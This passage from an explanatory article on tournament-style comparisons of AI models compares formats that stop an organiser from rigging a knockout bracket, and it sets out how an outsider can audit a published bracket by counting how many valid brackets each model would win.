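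For eight models and one reversed result per run, the limit is eight rounds, and a full eight-round bracket has 255 matches. Playing every match as a best-of-three also protects against one reversed result and takes at most 21 games. Efremenko and colleagues object that the share of false results best-of-three can tolerate shrinks as the field grows. That matters for the theory, but in a field of eight, best-of-three needs far fewer games.

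The theorem adds no protection against a fixed bracket, because it assumes that one model beats all the others, and such a model wins every ordinary bracket anyway. The eight-model example has no such model, because a1 loses to x. Efremenko and colleagues leave open whether equally short brackets can work without a strongest model.

The table compares what each format takes away from the organiser. The last two columns give the number of matches for one complete tournament.

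| Safeguard | Control it removes | Control that remains | 8 models | 64 models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public random draw | Placing models in the bracket | Entrants, seeds | 7 | 63 |
| New random draw for every prompt | Most of the effect of any one draw | Entrants, prompts | 7 per prompt | 63 per prompt |
| Round robin | Bracket and seeds | Entrants | 28 | 2,016 |
| Swiss system, 3 or 6 rounds | None over first place, if the organiser picks the pairs | Entrants, pairings | 12 | 192 |
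| Double elimination | None | Entrants, seeds, draw, link function | 14 | 126 |
| Redundancy, k = 1 | Reversing one result per run | Entrants, seeds, draw | up to 255 | up to 4,095 |

### Auditing a published knockout

If the organiser used none of these safeguards, an outsider can still check how much the result depended on the draw. They obtain the full win table, count the valid brackets each model would win, and compare the announced winner's share with the others'.

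The algorithm of Manurangsi and Suksompong produces these counts for all the models. Like the search for a winning bracket, it works up from small groups, but it counts brackets instead of only checking whether one exists. For each group S and each member j, it calculates f(j, S), the number of ways to arrange the group's matches so that j wins. It tries every way of splitting S into two halves, with T as the half containing j, and every model k in the other half that j beats:

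f(j, S) = the sum over all T and k of f(j, T) × f(k, the rest of S)

If a group has the wrong number of seeds for a valid bracket, its count is zero.

In the eight-model example without seeds, x can win only if a2, a3 and a4 are in its half, which gives it a count of 3 × 3 = 9. The other counts are 216 for a1, 30 for each b and 0 for each weak a, matching the earlier hand calculation. If the organiser announced x as the winner, the audit would show a share of 2.9%, compared with 68.6% for a1.

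Such a small share shows that x needed a particular kind of draw, but not that anyone arranged it. An honest random draw also makes x the winner 1 time in 35. If one organiser in a hundred rigs the bracket for x and the rest draw at random, only about 26% of x's wins come from rigged brackets. A large share doesn't prove honesty either. An organiser who wanted a1 to win could have raised its chance from 68.6% to 100% by choosing one of the 216 brackets in which it wins.

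When matches are uncertain, it is better to compare a model's chance of winning in the published bracket with its average chance over all valid brackets. If the expected winner of each match wins 90% of the time, x has a 61% chance in its best bracket and 7.4% on average. The auditor can run this test before the first match, and it can also detect a failed attempt to fix the bracket. But every bracket favours some model, so the auditor should decide in advance which one to test. The obvious choice is a model that belongs to the organiser or a sponsor.

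The main obstacle is getting the win table, because an eight-model knockout reveals only seven of the 28 results. The seven results from x's winning bracket are consistent with the original table, in which x wins nine of the 315 brackets, with the version in which a4 beats x and x wins three, and with a table in which x beats every other model and wins all 315. The auditor therefore has to get the other results from the organiser or play the missing matches. Playing them requires access to the same versions of the models, with the same settings, prompts and judge.

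The auditor also needs the seeding rule and the ranking behind it, because a false ranking can make a suspicious bracket comply with the rule. For the 2025 chess exhibition, the auditor would need Kaggle's internal preliminary results. The auditor should also have records of any redraws, withdrawals and rejected entrants, because a published bracket doesn't show how many other brackets the organiser discarded.
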